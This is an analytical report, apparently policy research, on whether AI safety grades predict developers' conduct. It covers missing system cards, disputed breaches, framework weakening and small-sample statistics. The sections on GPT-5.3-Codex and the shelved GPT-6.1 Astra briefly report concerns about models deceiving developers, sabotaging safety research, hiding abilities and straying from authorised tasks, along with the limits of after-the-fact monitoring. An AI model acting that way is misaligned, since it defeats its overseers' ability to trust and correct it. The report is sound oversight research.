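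For 18 firm-years, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/18, or about 17% a year for each firm. Eypasch and colleagues recommend this shortcut only for more than 30 observations, and the exact limit is 15%. Either way, two years without an event at any of the nine firms don't rule out a yearly risk of roughly one in six at each firm.

A clean record is even less useful for comparing firms. The three leaders' six firm-years would give an upper limit of 39% a year, and the other six firms' twelve firm-years would give a limit of 22%. The leaders' limit is higher only because there are fewer of them. Lowering the limit for all nine firms to 1% would take about 300 firm-years, or 33 years.

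These limits are worst cases. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* (Quigley, Revie and Dawson) proposes 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which gives a much lower 2.2% for 18 firm-years. But this formula also depends only on n, the number of observations, so it can't show which group is safer either.

One catastrophe would not show whether the rankings predict conduct. If all nine firms had the same risk, the first catastrophe would have an 11% chance of happening at the lowest-graded firm and a 67% chance of happening at one of the six lowest-graded firms. It would take eight independent catastrophes, all at those six firms, for the probability of such a result under equal risk to fall below 5%. Analysts therefore have to use more common outcomes, such as missing system cards, and argue separately that these are evidence about the rare ones.

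*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly anyone looked for events when a record shows none. For AI developers, this is a question about *detection*, the chance that an event becomes publicly known. If only half of events became known, the 15% limit would apply only to known events, and the limit for all events would be about 31%. Outsiders would presumably notice a catastrophe, but they could easily miss a stolen model or a failed safety test.

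A study of developers also has to consider *exposure*, the number of chances each developer had for an event to occur, just as a medical study has to consider how many patients it followed and for how long. Firm-years are a crude measure of exposure because they count a developer with hundreds of millions of users the same as one with a few thousand.

### Why more editions add little

The four editions of the AI Safety Index contain 30 company grades, but most of these are repeated grades of the same nine firms, so they provide less information than grades of 30 separate firms would. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb, 2022), a guide for economists, explains how to allow for this. In the simplest case, where each firm contributes M observations and any two of them have a correlation of c, the variance of an estimate is 1 + (M − 1)c times as large as it would be if all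 the observations were independent.

Suppose a rater graded nine firms in four editions, and c was 0.8. The factor would be 1 + 3 × 0.8 = 3.4, so the 36 observations would be worth about as much as 10.6 independent ones. If c was 1, they would be worth nine. The true value of c for the index could well be high, because consecutive editions share most of their indicators and panellists as well as their companies.

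Standard software can correct for this clustering, but the corrections work poorly with few firms. MacKinnon and colleagues report that a common method can be fairly reliable with 20 clusters in very favourable cases but unreliable with 200 in bad ones. The method is especially likely to understate uncertainty when only a few clusters have the trait being studied, as when three of the nine firms are leaders.

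The corrections also assume that the firms are independent, but AI developers are not, because they compete for the same customers and staff and often face the same laws. Of the four developers that loosened their pledges to pause, some made their new conditions depend on what competitors do, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also found that five developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in the EU and US approached. Within days of each other in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause, but only if rivals in several countries stopped too.

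Four loosened pledges may amount to one piece of evidence rather than four if the same competitive race led to them all. A shared cause can also make high grades appear to predict bad conduct. Raters give credit for pledges, and only a company that has made a pledge can drop it. If competition pushed every developer to drop its pledges, the broken pledges would be concentrated among the companies that had earned credit for making them.

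Comparing firms within the same period removes any influence that affects all of them equally, but not those that affect only some of them, such as a law in one country.

### Choosing the outcome after the fact

Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, showed how easily researchers can find an effect that doesn't exist. They had students listen to either the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or a control song, and reported that the Beatles song made listeners almost a year and a half younger. The data were real and the result was significant at the 5% level, but they got it by making choices during the analysis that readers couldn't see. In their simulations, the freedom to choose between two related outcomes or average them raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 9.5%. Adding three other common freedoms raised it to 60.7%.

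Someone checking AI grades has at least as much freedom. They could count late system cards, weakened frameworks, broken promises, incidents or lawsuits. They could use grades from any of four raters, start the follow-up period at the evidence cut-off or the publication date, and include or omit a newcomer such as Mistral. These options alone allow 5 × 4 × 2 × 2, or 80, analyses. If the grades predicted nothing, an analyst who tested ten independent outcomes at the 5% level would still have about a 40% chance of finding at least one statistically significant result.

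Even if an analyst runs only one of these tests, the result can mislead if the analyst would have chosen a different test had the data been different, as Gelman and Loken (2013) point out in *The garden of forking paths*. Suppose an analyst remembers the Grok image scandal of January 2026, decides that image abuse is the obvious outcome to study, and runs one test in good faith. If the scandal had been about privacy at another company, privacy would have seemed the obvious outcome. Gelman and Loken add that the danger is greatest with small samples and noisy measurements, and research on AI grades has both.

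*Type I Error Rates are Not Usually Inflated* (2023) argues that flexibility in choosing analyses inflates error rates only for a joint claim about all the analyses a researcher might have run, and that most researchers make a narrower claim about the one test they ran. This is a reasonable defence of a finding about, say, late system cards at nine companies in one year. It doesn't support the general claim that grades predict conduct, because that claim covers every outcome the analyst could have picked.

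### A better test

The simplest remedy is to choose the outcome measures in advance. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* describes a procedure in which researchers specify the design and analysis, post the plan publicly before they see the outcomes, and report every analysis they planned. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that preregistration can be useful even when the data already exist. An analyst could register a plan for testing the 2024 grades, but would already know about the most famous events since then, so a plan for next year's conduct would be more convincing.

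Such a plan might name one edition of the index and one main outcome, such as the share of major models released in the following twelve months that had a system card on release day. It would have to define "major" and specify whether a two-page summary counts as a system card. These details matter because even thorough records of researchers' choices may not explain their results. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites an experiment with many independent research teams in which the choices the organisers identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in findings.

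The people who code the outcomes should also not see the grades. Zhu's study of framework revisions has useful precedents, including a fixed codebook, public data and a second coding of disputed items by language models without access to the earlier codes.

Using the model release as the unit of analysis lets researchers divide each firm's failures by its number of releases. Suppose one firm releases 20 models in a year and two lack a system card, while another releases three models and one lacks a card. The first firm has more failures but a lower failure rate, 10% compared with 33%. Other outcomes need other denominators, such as the number of users for misuse or the number of written promises for broken promises.

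The analyst still has to treat each firm's releases as a group, because a company that skips one system card is more likely to skip the next. This means a permutation test should shuffle grades among firms, not among individual releases. Zhu did something similar when comparing two ways developers explain changes to their frameworks. The 392 changes came from only eight revisions, three explained in prose and five in itemised lists. Zhu therefore tested all 56 ways of splitting the revisions into groups of three and five, and found that the gap of about eight percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.13).

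Sixty releases from nine firms would make each firm's failure rate more precise, but the correlation would still be based on only nine firms. With more firms, a weaker correlation would be enough for statistical significance. The University of York's table puts the threshold at 0.503 for 12 firms, 0.429 for 16 and 0.306 for 30. But smaller developers may not face the same risks or make the same promises, so adding them could make the comparison less fair.

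A good plan would also check whether the grades predict conduct better than assuming that every firm will repeat last year's conduct. It could then test whether a rise in a firm's grade preceded an improvement in that firm's conduct. Comparing each firm with itself controls for fixed traits such as country and founding date, but it relies on changes in grades, which are noisy.

### How far one breach should move a belief

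A customer or job applicant can't wait for a sample of 30 firms and has to judge one company now. Bayes' rule shows how much a single event should change that judgment. The new odds that a belief is true equal the earlier odds multiplied by how many times more likely the event is if the belief is true than if it is false.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are two kinds of firm. A reliable firm publicly breaks a written safety promise in 10% of years, and an unreliable one does so in 40%. A reader thinks a firm has an 80% chance of being reliable, or odds of 4 to 1, because it received a high grade. Then the firm breaks a promise. A breach is only a quarter as likely at a reliable firm, so the reader should lower the odds to 1 to 1, or a 50% chance.

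That is a big change in the reader's opinion of the firm, but the forecast changes less. The probability of a breach in the following year rises from 16% to 25%, so the reader should still expect the firm to keep its promises that year. A clean year would have raised the belief only from 80% to 86%. After the breach, it would take four clean years to bring the belief back above 80%.

The starting belief matters a lot. If a low grade had led the reader to start at 40%, the same breach would have reduced the belief to 14%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends stating starting beliefs openly and using all available information to form them, particularly when an event has never happened. A grade can be part of that information, but how much weight it deserves depends on how well grades predict conduct, which nobody has yet measured.

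The reason for the breach matters too. Suppose intense competition leads reliable firms to break a promise in 30% of years, and unreliable ones in 45%. A breach would then reduce the reader's belief that the firm is reliable from 80% to 73%, because the breach would mostly reflect pressure on the whole industry.

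## Missing safety reports and other broken promises

The promise to publish a safety report is the easiest of AI developers' promises to check, because anyone can see when a model came out and whether a system card came with it. If safety grades predict any kind of conduct, they should predict whether developers keep this promise.

A *documentation lapse* is the release of a major model with no system card, a late one, or one that contains no results on dangerous capabilities such as help with biological weapons. A *breach* is conduct that contradicts a promise specific enough to be broken. The promise must make clear which models it covers and what the company will do, and it must include a date if lateness is to count as a breach.

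### Three disputed cases

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. Nolan and Kahn (2025) reported in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, published in Fortune, that the model still had no system card two weeks later. In the White House commitments of 2023, Google had promised a report on every major public release more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The company advertised the model as the leader on common benchmarks, so the promise almost certainly covered it. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming".

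Google published a card on 16 April, after users had relied on the model for three weeks without the information the report was meant to give them. This was a lapse under any reading. It was less clearly a breach, because the promise set no deadline and a lenient reader could say that Google kept it by publishing the card.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and never published a card for it, saying that it was not a frontier model and so didn't need one. The scope of the White House commitments supports OpenAI's position. As Wang and colleagues point out, the first seven companies to sign made promises only about models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". The missing card therefore counts as a lapse but not as a breach. Read literally, the first seven companies' wording would let any company that trails the industry leader release model after model without a report.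 The companies that signed two months later instead made promises about any model more powerful than their own best one.

xAI didn't sign the White House commitments at all. It did sign the Seoul commitments of 2024, in which companies promised to disclose what their models can do and to be open about their risk assessments. xAI then released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a card. According to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, the company did not answer questions about whether a card existed. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Tests with secret results don't fulfil a promise of openness. The Seoul text allows companies to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive business details, but xAI gave no such reason. This looks more like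 a breach than Google's case does, although the Seoul promise also lacks a deadline.

### The lapses and the grades in force

The table, compiled for this report, lists lapses at developers that had a grade from the Future of Life Institute when they released the model. Ranks are out of the number of companies in that edition.

| Model | Released | Grade in force | System card | Delay | Company's explanation |
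|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | 2 February 2025 | D+, 3rd of 6 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days | None known |
| Grok 3 (xAI) | 17 February 2025 | D−, 5th of 6 | None by July 2025 | At least 5 months | None known |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | D+, 2nd of 6 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | Report "forthcoming" |
| Llama 4 (Meta) | 5 April 2025 | F, 6th of 6 | On release, with little on dangerous capabilities | 0 days | None known |
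| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | D+, 3rd of 6 | None | No card | Not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | D, 4th of 7 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days | No answer to questions |
| GLM-4.6 (Z.ai) | 30 September 2025 | F, 6th of 7 | No dangerous-capability results | No results | None known |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 8 July 2026 | F, 7th of 9 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days | None known |

A late model card can easily be recorded as missing, as Grok 4.5 shows. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported on the news site Forkast that the model had come out with no safety documentation, and an analyst who relied on that report alone would have recorded the wrong outcome. (xAI has used the name SpaceXAI since the rocket company SpaceX took it over.) The company's website carries SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated 14 July, six days after the launch that Axios' *Scoop* (2026)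 covered. The card has results on hacking, biology, chemistry and resistance to *jailbreaks*, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

A published model card can also be unreliable. In the first version of its card for Grok 4.5, xAI compared the model with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on a hacking test and gave Opus a score of 0% because it had refused to attempt the tasks. Six days later, a revised version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) changed Opus's score to 78.1%, a figure taken from Anthropic's own documents. The revision also cut Grok's score on a search test from 85.3% to 38.4%. The lower figure is probably a copying error, because it is the same as Grok's score on an unrelated database test in the same document.

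Some lapses are missing from the table because the developer had no grade at the time. DeepSeek released R1 and Alibaba released Qwen3-Max before receiving their first grades. According to an evidence sheet that the Future of Life Institute compiled in November 2025, neither company published anything on dangerous capabilities for these models. Mistral received its first grade only in July 2026, when the institute gave Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba an F for risk assessment. These grades suggest that the gaps continued into 2026, but they don't show what each company published with each model, or when.

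News coverage is uneven too. Fortune reported Google's missing card within days because Google had published such reports before and had promised to continue. Few English-language journalists report it when a Chinese developer that has never published dangerous-capability results releases another model without them. A count of press reports would therefore make the more open companies look worse than they are.

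### Did the grades go with the lapses?

Of the six companies that had grades at the start of 2025, all but Anthropic, which had the highest grade, had at least one lapse during the year. This fits the ranking, but if exactly one of six companies has a clean record, there is a one-in-six chance that it will be the top-ranked one by luck. The grades didn't separate the other five by whether they had lapses, since all of them did.

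The grades were somewhat better at predicting how serious a lapse was. Google and OpenAI, ranked second and third, each published a late card after about three weeks. xAI took six weeks to publish one for Grok 4 and had published none for Grok 3 after five months. Z.ai published no dangerous-capability results for GLM-4.6. But OpenAI never published a card for GPT-4.1, and xAI's shortest delay came when its grade was lowest.

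Delay is a poor measure for companies that publish on time but leave things out, so another test of the grades is how many areas each company's card covered. The institute's evidence sheet of November 2025 has four areas: biological and chemical weapons, hacking, the automation of AI research, and scheming or other misaligned behaviour. The next table shows the number of areas in which the sheet records any testing of one leading model from each company. All six models came out after the evidence cut-off for the December 2024 grades. The count and the calculations that follow are original to this report.

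| Developer | December 2024 grade | Model | Areas covered, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C, 2.13 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 |
| Google DeepMind | D+, 1.55 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 |
| OpenAI | D+, 1.32 | GPT-5 | 4 |
| Z.ai | D, 1.11 | GLM-4.6 | 0 |
| xAI | D−, 0.75 | Grok 4 | 3 |
| Meta | F, 0.65 | Llama 4 | 2 |

If tied companies share an average rank, the rank correlation between grade and coverage is 0.76. The six coverage results can be assigned to the six companies in 120 distinct ways, and seven of these fit the grades at least as well as the actual assignment does. The probability of such a good match by chance is therefore 5.8%, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

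Nearly all of the agreement comes from the gap between the top three companies and the bottom three. The order within the bottom three is wrong, since Z.ai had the best grade of that group but the emptiest report. A forecast that only placed the top three above the bottom three would have had a correlation of 0.93, well above that of the full ranking.

This result is probably too favourable to the index. The institute gave the grades and compiled the evidence sheet, and its 2024 grades already reflected how companies tested their earlier models. The three leaders may have kept up an existing habit. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the tests. Meta gets credit for biological weapons because it mentioned having run tests, though it didn't disclose their scope or methods. Without that credit, Meta would have one area instead of two, but the order would be the same.

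### How the White House scores fared

Wang and colleagues assessed companies against the White House commitments using evidence up to the end of 2024 and 30 yes-or-no indicators, seven of which concern public reporting. Two researchers independently scored every company, agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta followed with 67% each, and Apple came last with 13%.

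The researchers ignored news reports and leaks, and they did not deduct points for contrary conduct. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no images or audio could automatically earn the points for watermarking them. The scores are therefore best read as a measure of how much evidence of effort a company had published, and a company could score well while breaking a promise elsewhere.

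Only four of the 16 companies also appear in the AI Safety Index. Their record in 2025 looks like this:

| Developer | White House score | Lapses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 2 (Deep Research, GPT-4.1) |
| Anthropic | 80% | 0 |
| Google | 77% | 1 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Meta | 67% | 1 (Llama 4) |

OpenAI had the highest score and the most lapses. The rank correlation between a high score and a clean record is −0.32, compared with 0.63 for the December 2024 index grades of the same four companies. With only four companies, both figures are weak evidence. OpenAI also releases more products than most of its rivals, so it has more opportunities to be late.

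OpenAI missed only five of the 30 indicators, and it met the one on reporting safety evaluations. Just over a month after the evidence cut-off, it released Deep Research without a system card. The researchers had scored each company on one flagship model, and a good report on that model was a weak guide to whether the next model would have a report on time.

In 2026 OpenAI also faced the two most detailed public allegations that a developer had broken its own safety framework.

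### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's grade at the time was a C+, the second highest. The company published a long system card the same day, so the documentation was not late or missing. The dispute is about whether OpenAI broke a promise in its safety framework.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that this was the company's first model to reach the "high" level for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that under OpenAI's framework, the company may not release a model at that level without safeguards in place. To guard against misuse by customers, OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, ran an automated monitor on conversations and required users who often sought risky help to verify their identity.

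The allegation concerns a different danger, that the model itself might deceive its developers, sabotage safety research or hide its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that the framework also required safeguards against this and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI also broke California's SB 53, which makes such frameworks binding. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

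OpenAI had anticipated the problem in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). It wrote that it had recently realised the wording of its framework was "ambiguous", because readers could take it to require these safeguards whenever OpenAI used a highly capable hacking model internally. The company said it had meant to require them only when such skill occurs "in conjunction with" *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex.

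Critics disputed both parts of this reply. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project said OpenAI couldn't show that the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led public tests of how long AI can work alone. It added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

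The system card contains evidence for both sides. In OpenAI's favour, the company disclosed its interpretation. It had no firm proof that the model reached the high level and applied the rating as a precaution. It had also been monitoring its own staff's use of such models for five months, and took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to act against its developers' wishes.

But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also conceded that its monitoring worked only after the fact and couldn't prevent harm the way a full set of safeguards would. A US government team that tested the model before release found that it kept making progress on difficult hacking tasks for tens of hours. This makes OpenAI's conclusion harder to trust, though it doesn't prove that the model could have carried out a long act of sabotage.

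OpenAI also treated two kinds of uncertainty differently. It assumed that the model had dangerous hacking skills because it couldn't rule them out, but when it couldn't reliably measure the model's autonomy, it concluded that the safeguards were unnecessary. It could have taken the more cautious first approach in both cases.

An analyst recording the outcome has to decide how to read an unclear promise. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it. OpenAI's conduct would count as a breach under that rule, but not if the analyst goes by what the company says it meant. The stricter rule prevents a company from protecting itself by writing vaguely and explaining later. It is probably fairest to record the case as disputed and calculate the results both ways.

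### Later allegations and the lawsuit

The Midas Project's second allegation, made in September 2026, depends less on interpretation. In May, OpenAI had published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. It committed the company to assess every new model in four areas (hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and to assign a risk tier from one to three in each. But OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July or GPT-6 Astra in September, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*.

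OpenAI again said it was complying. It pointed to its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it had published test results for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under that policy. But the Midas Project notes that the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned the tiers privately or not at all. If the commitment includes publication, as the Midas Project argues, this is a clearer breach than the February case, because the commitment covers every new model and describes a specific action.

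No court or regulator is known to have ruled on either allegation. In February, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In September, the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI for information as part of an investigation into a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face. The state sued OpenAI in November. According to the office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) says the suit is over deceptive safety claims as well as dangerous models.

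A lawsuit contains only one side's allegations, so an analyst shouldn't yet count it as a proven breach. If the state wins, the grade in force will be the C+ for conduct between November 2025 and early June 2026, and the C for later conduct.

In the July 2026 edition of the index, the institute's own reviewers concluded that stated commitments were an unreliable guide to actual safety practice. They found that reassuring public statements from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match the companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. Yet written promises make up about a third of the index, by the breakdown earlier in this report.

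### Missed framework deadlines

Promises with dates are rarer but much easier to judge. xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and promised a revised version within three months, by 10 May. The final framework is dated 20 August, the same day as the Grok 4 model card and 102 days after the deadline. xAI clearly broke this promise, and its most recent grade at the time was a D−.

Some companies have missed a deadline by much longer. Z.ai, Mistral and the other signatories of the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks by the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Z.ai and Mistral to publish full frameworks, and it said Z.ai had none. DeepSeek and Alibaba had not published frameworks either, but they broke no promise because they never signed the commitments. A ranking by number of broken promises would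 therefore place DeepSeek above Z.ai, even though neither has published a framework.

Of the six companies with grades in February 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta met the Paris deadline. Z.ai missed it, and xAI had only a draft. Those two ranked fourth and fifth, while Meta, which ranked last, met the deadline. If the grades were unrelated to which two companies fell short, they would fit the outcome this well or better for four of the 15 possible pairs, or 27% of the time. This comparison excludes companies' later edits to their frameworks.

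### Promises that companies kept

OpenAI also provides the clearest recent example of restraint. In September 2026 the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

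OpenAI gave up a planned release of a leading model in a very competitive market, which is stronger evidence than another written promise would be. Its grade at the time was a C, the second highest. The decision counts as a kept promise only if a published rule required OpenAI to hold back a model with these test results. Otherwise, the company did more than it had promised, which is arguably better but doesn't show that its promises are reliable. Public pressure may also have contributed, since the decision came two weeks after the Midas Project's second allegation and during a state investigation.

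Watchdogs and journalists record kept promises less often than broken ones, partly because a kept promise usually produces no event to report. A system card published on release day, for example, rarely gets news coverage. A company that delays a model for safety reasons may also never disclose that the model existed. Even when outsiders learn of a delay, they can rarely tell whether safety was the reason or the product wasn't ready.

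The effect on the record can be large. OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, but most coverage of its promises in 2026 concerned what was missing. SpaceXAI published its card for Grok 4.5 late, but it also published one for Grok 4.6, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* refers to an official card for Grok 4.7 that documents tests of its safeguards. A list of lapses includes Grok 4.5 and leaves out Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7.

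An analyst can correct for this by listing a company's promises before checking whether it kept them. For each release, the analyst would list every document the company had promised and its due date, then mark each document as on time, late, incomplete or missing. The result can depend heavily on which promises the analyst lists. For GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI would score two out of two on publishing a system card and zero out of two on publishing the risk tiers.

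## Whether high-graded firms weakened their frameworks less

A company can avoid breaking a safety promise by changing it first. Developers write their own safety frameworks and can revise them whenever they like. If grades predict whether companies stand by their policies, companies with higher grades should weaken their frameworks less.

High-graded firms did not weaken their frameworks less in the revisions that followed the December 2025 grades. Anthropic ranked first and then weakened a larger share of its commitments than Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. But with only four companies, this could easily be luck, and Anthropic may have had more to weaken.

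### What counts as weakening

A revision *weakens* a commitment if the company promises less afterwards than it did before. This can happen in several ways:

- Narrower scope. In March 2025, Meta deleted the words "match or" from the sentence that defined which models its framework covered. Models that only matched the most capable ones then fell outside it.
- A higher threshold. Anthropic used to promise a written case for safety once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. As Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, explain, the next threshold is now a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one.
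- A softer obligation. OpenAI's promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing became a clause that leaves outside testing to the company's discretion.
- Removal. Anthropic dropped a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

A *clarification* changes the wording but not what the company has to do. It can be hard to tell whether an edit is a clarification. Anthropic (2026) described its April 2026 edits to its Responsible Scaling Policy as clarifications that did not significantly change the substance. Zhu compared the versions before and after the edits and judged that the edits weakened four commitments and added one.

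A *relocation* moves a promise into another document. In 2026, Anthropic moved its commitments on security audits from its main policy to a separate compliance framework. The old text described independent testing by renowned experts, while the new one states only that the company regularly tests its controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic has also withdrawn three earlier versions of the compliance framework, so outsiders can't check how that document has changed.

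Finally, a company may have a good reason to promise less. In October 2024, Anthropic extended the interval between its full assessments of a model from three months to six, because the shorter interval had forced its teams to put frequent testing ahead of good testing. This weakened the text of the framework, even if the decision was sensible. A fair record would list the weakening and include a separate assessment of the reason.

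Companies often make that second step difficult. Stelling and colleagues found that some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and they warn that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening unless companies publish what they changed and why. They cite Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research. The threshold used to refer to a specific pace of progress, for example twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Since September 2025 it has referred to substantial acceleration from "historical rates", which is much harder to test. Stelling and colleagues add that a stated limit on acceptable risk would make such changes easier to see, but all twelve companies scored below 25% on setting one.

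### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu's study of framework revisions provides the only systematic count. It compares twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver.

Zhu compared the old and new versions one commitment at a time, counting any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, however firmly or loosely. For each commitment in the old version, Zhu looked for the passage in the new version that covered the same thing. The commitment could be unchanged, stronger, weaker, gone, or present only in another document or a non-binding section. Zhu then searched the new version for commitments that were not in the old one.

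A change counted as *material* if it affected the scope of a commitment, its threshold, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Fixed rules settled many borderline cases. For example, dropping an item from a list that began with "including" was material, but dropping one from a list given only as examples was not.

Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. Companies weakened, removed or relocated the commitment in 230 of them (75%) and strengthened it in the rest. They also added 173 new commitments. Weakenings made up most of the changes in nine of the twelve revisions, and their overall share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is left out.

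Commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weakened, which pushed the result towards weakening. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%. Leaving out relocations makes almost no difference.

Zhu also checked what companies told the public about their changes. Eight of the revisions came with an account, such as a changelog or a blog post. Those revisions contained 392 material changes, including additions. For 64% of these changes, the company's account didn't specify which commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30%, the company didn't mention the general topic there. For instance, when Google DeepMind removed the figure of twice the earlier rate, it announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. xAI published no account of any of its four revisions.

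Companies' accounts failed to identify 70% of weakenings, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The gap nearly disappears if any mention of the topic counts as disclosure, so companies mostly mentioned the subject of a weakening without saying that they had loosened the framework. Zhu draws no conclusion about motives, because the people who write changelogs may simply prefer to describe new features.

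The main limitation is that language models did much of the coding. A Claude model made the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 of the others. The same model later repeated the full coding three times, and Zhu re-examined the 249 entries on which any of these runs disagreed with the existing codes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries and found weakening in 78% and 77% of the changes, compared with 85% under Zhu's codes.

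No one other than Zhu coded anything independently, and Zhu also wrote the rules and settled the disputes. The models agreed well on whether a commitment had become weaker, but less well on whether a company had disclosed the change, so the 75% is more reliable than the 64%. The models could still have agreed because they made the same mistakes. Claude is made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. Any favouritism would presumably have helped Anthropic, yet the company's 2026 revision has one of the highest weakening shares.

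### The revisions and the grades in force

The next table matches Zhu's counts with grades from the AI Safety Index. It covers every traced revision by a company that had a grade at the time, except for one that changed a single commitment in an xAI draft. The last column leaves out additions.

| Company | New version | Grade in force | Weakened, out of old commitments changed |
|---|---|---|---|
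| OpenAI | 15 April 2025 | D+, 3rd of 6 | 30 of 32 (94%) |
| xAI | 20 August 2025 | D, 4th of 7 | 17 of 27 (63%) |
| Google DeepMind | 22 September 2025 | C−, 3rd of 7 | 17 of 23 (74%) |
| xAI | 30 December 2025 | D, 4th of 8 | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| Anthropic | 24 February 2026 | C+, 1st of 8 | 56 of 60 (93%) |
| Meta | 7 April 2026 | D, 6th of 8 | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Google DeepMind | 17 April 2026 | C, 3rd of 8 | 6 of 16 (38%) |
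| xAI | 30 June 2026 | F, 7th of 9 | 24 of 34 (71%) |

xAI's last revision came 27 days after the evidence cut-off for the July 2026 index, so the grade in force was already the F.

A company's previous revision is a poor predictor of its next one. The share of changes that weakened the framework halved at Google DeepMind between September 2025 and April 2026, while at xAI it nearly tripled in six months.

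### Did higher grades go with less weakening?

Four companies have revised their frameworks since the December 2025 grades. The table below compares their grades with three measures of weakening. For xAI, it uses the larger revision, from June 2026. The correlations were calculated for this report from Zhu's counts. A positive correlation would mean that companies with higher grades weakened their frameworks less.

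| Weakened commitments as a share of | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI | Meta | Rank correlation, December grades | Rank correlation, xAI at its July grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old commitments changed | 56/60 (93%) | 6/16 (38%) | 24/34 (71%) | 11/24 (46%) | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| All changes, including additions | 56/86 (65%) | 6/27 (22%) | 24/44 (55%) | 11/81 (14%) | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| All commitments in the old text | 56/69 (81%) | 6/39 (15%) | 24/48 (50%) | 11/49 (22%) | −0.4 | −0.2 |

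In the first row, the order from least to most weakening is Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Anthropic. The order from highest to lowest December grade is Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta. The two ranks differ by 3 for Anthropic, 1 for Google DeepMind, 0 for xAI and 2 for Meta. The squares of these differences add up to 14, so the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 14) / (4 × 15), or −0.4.

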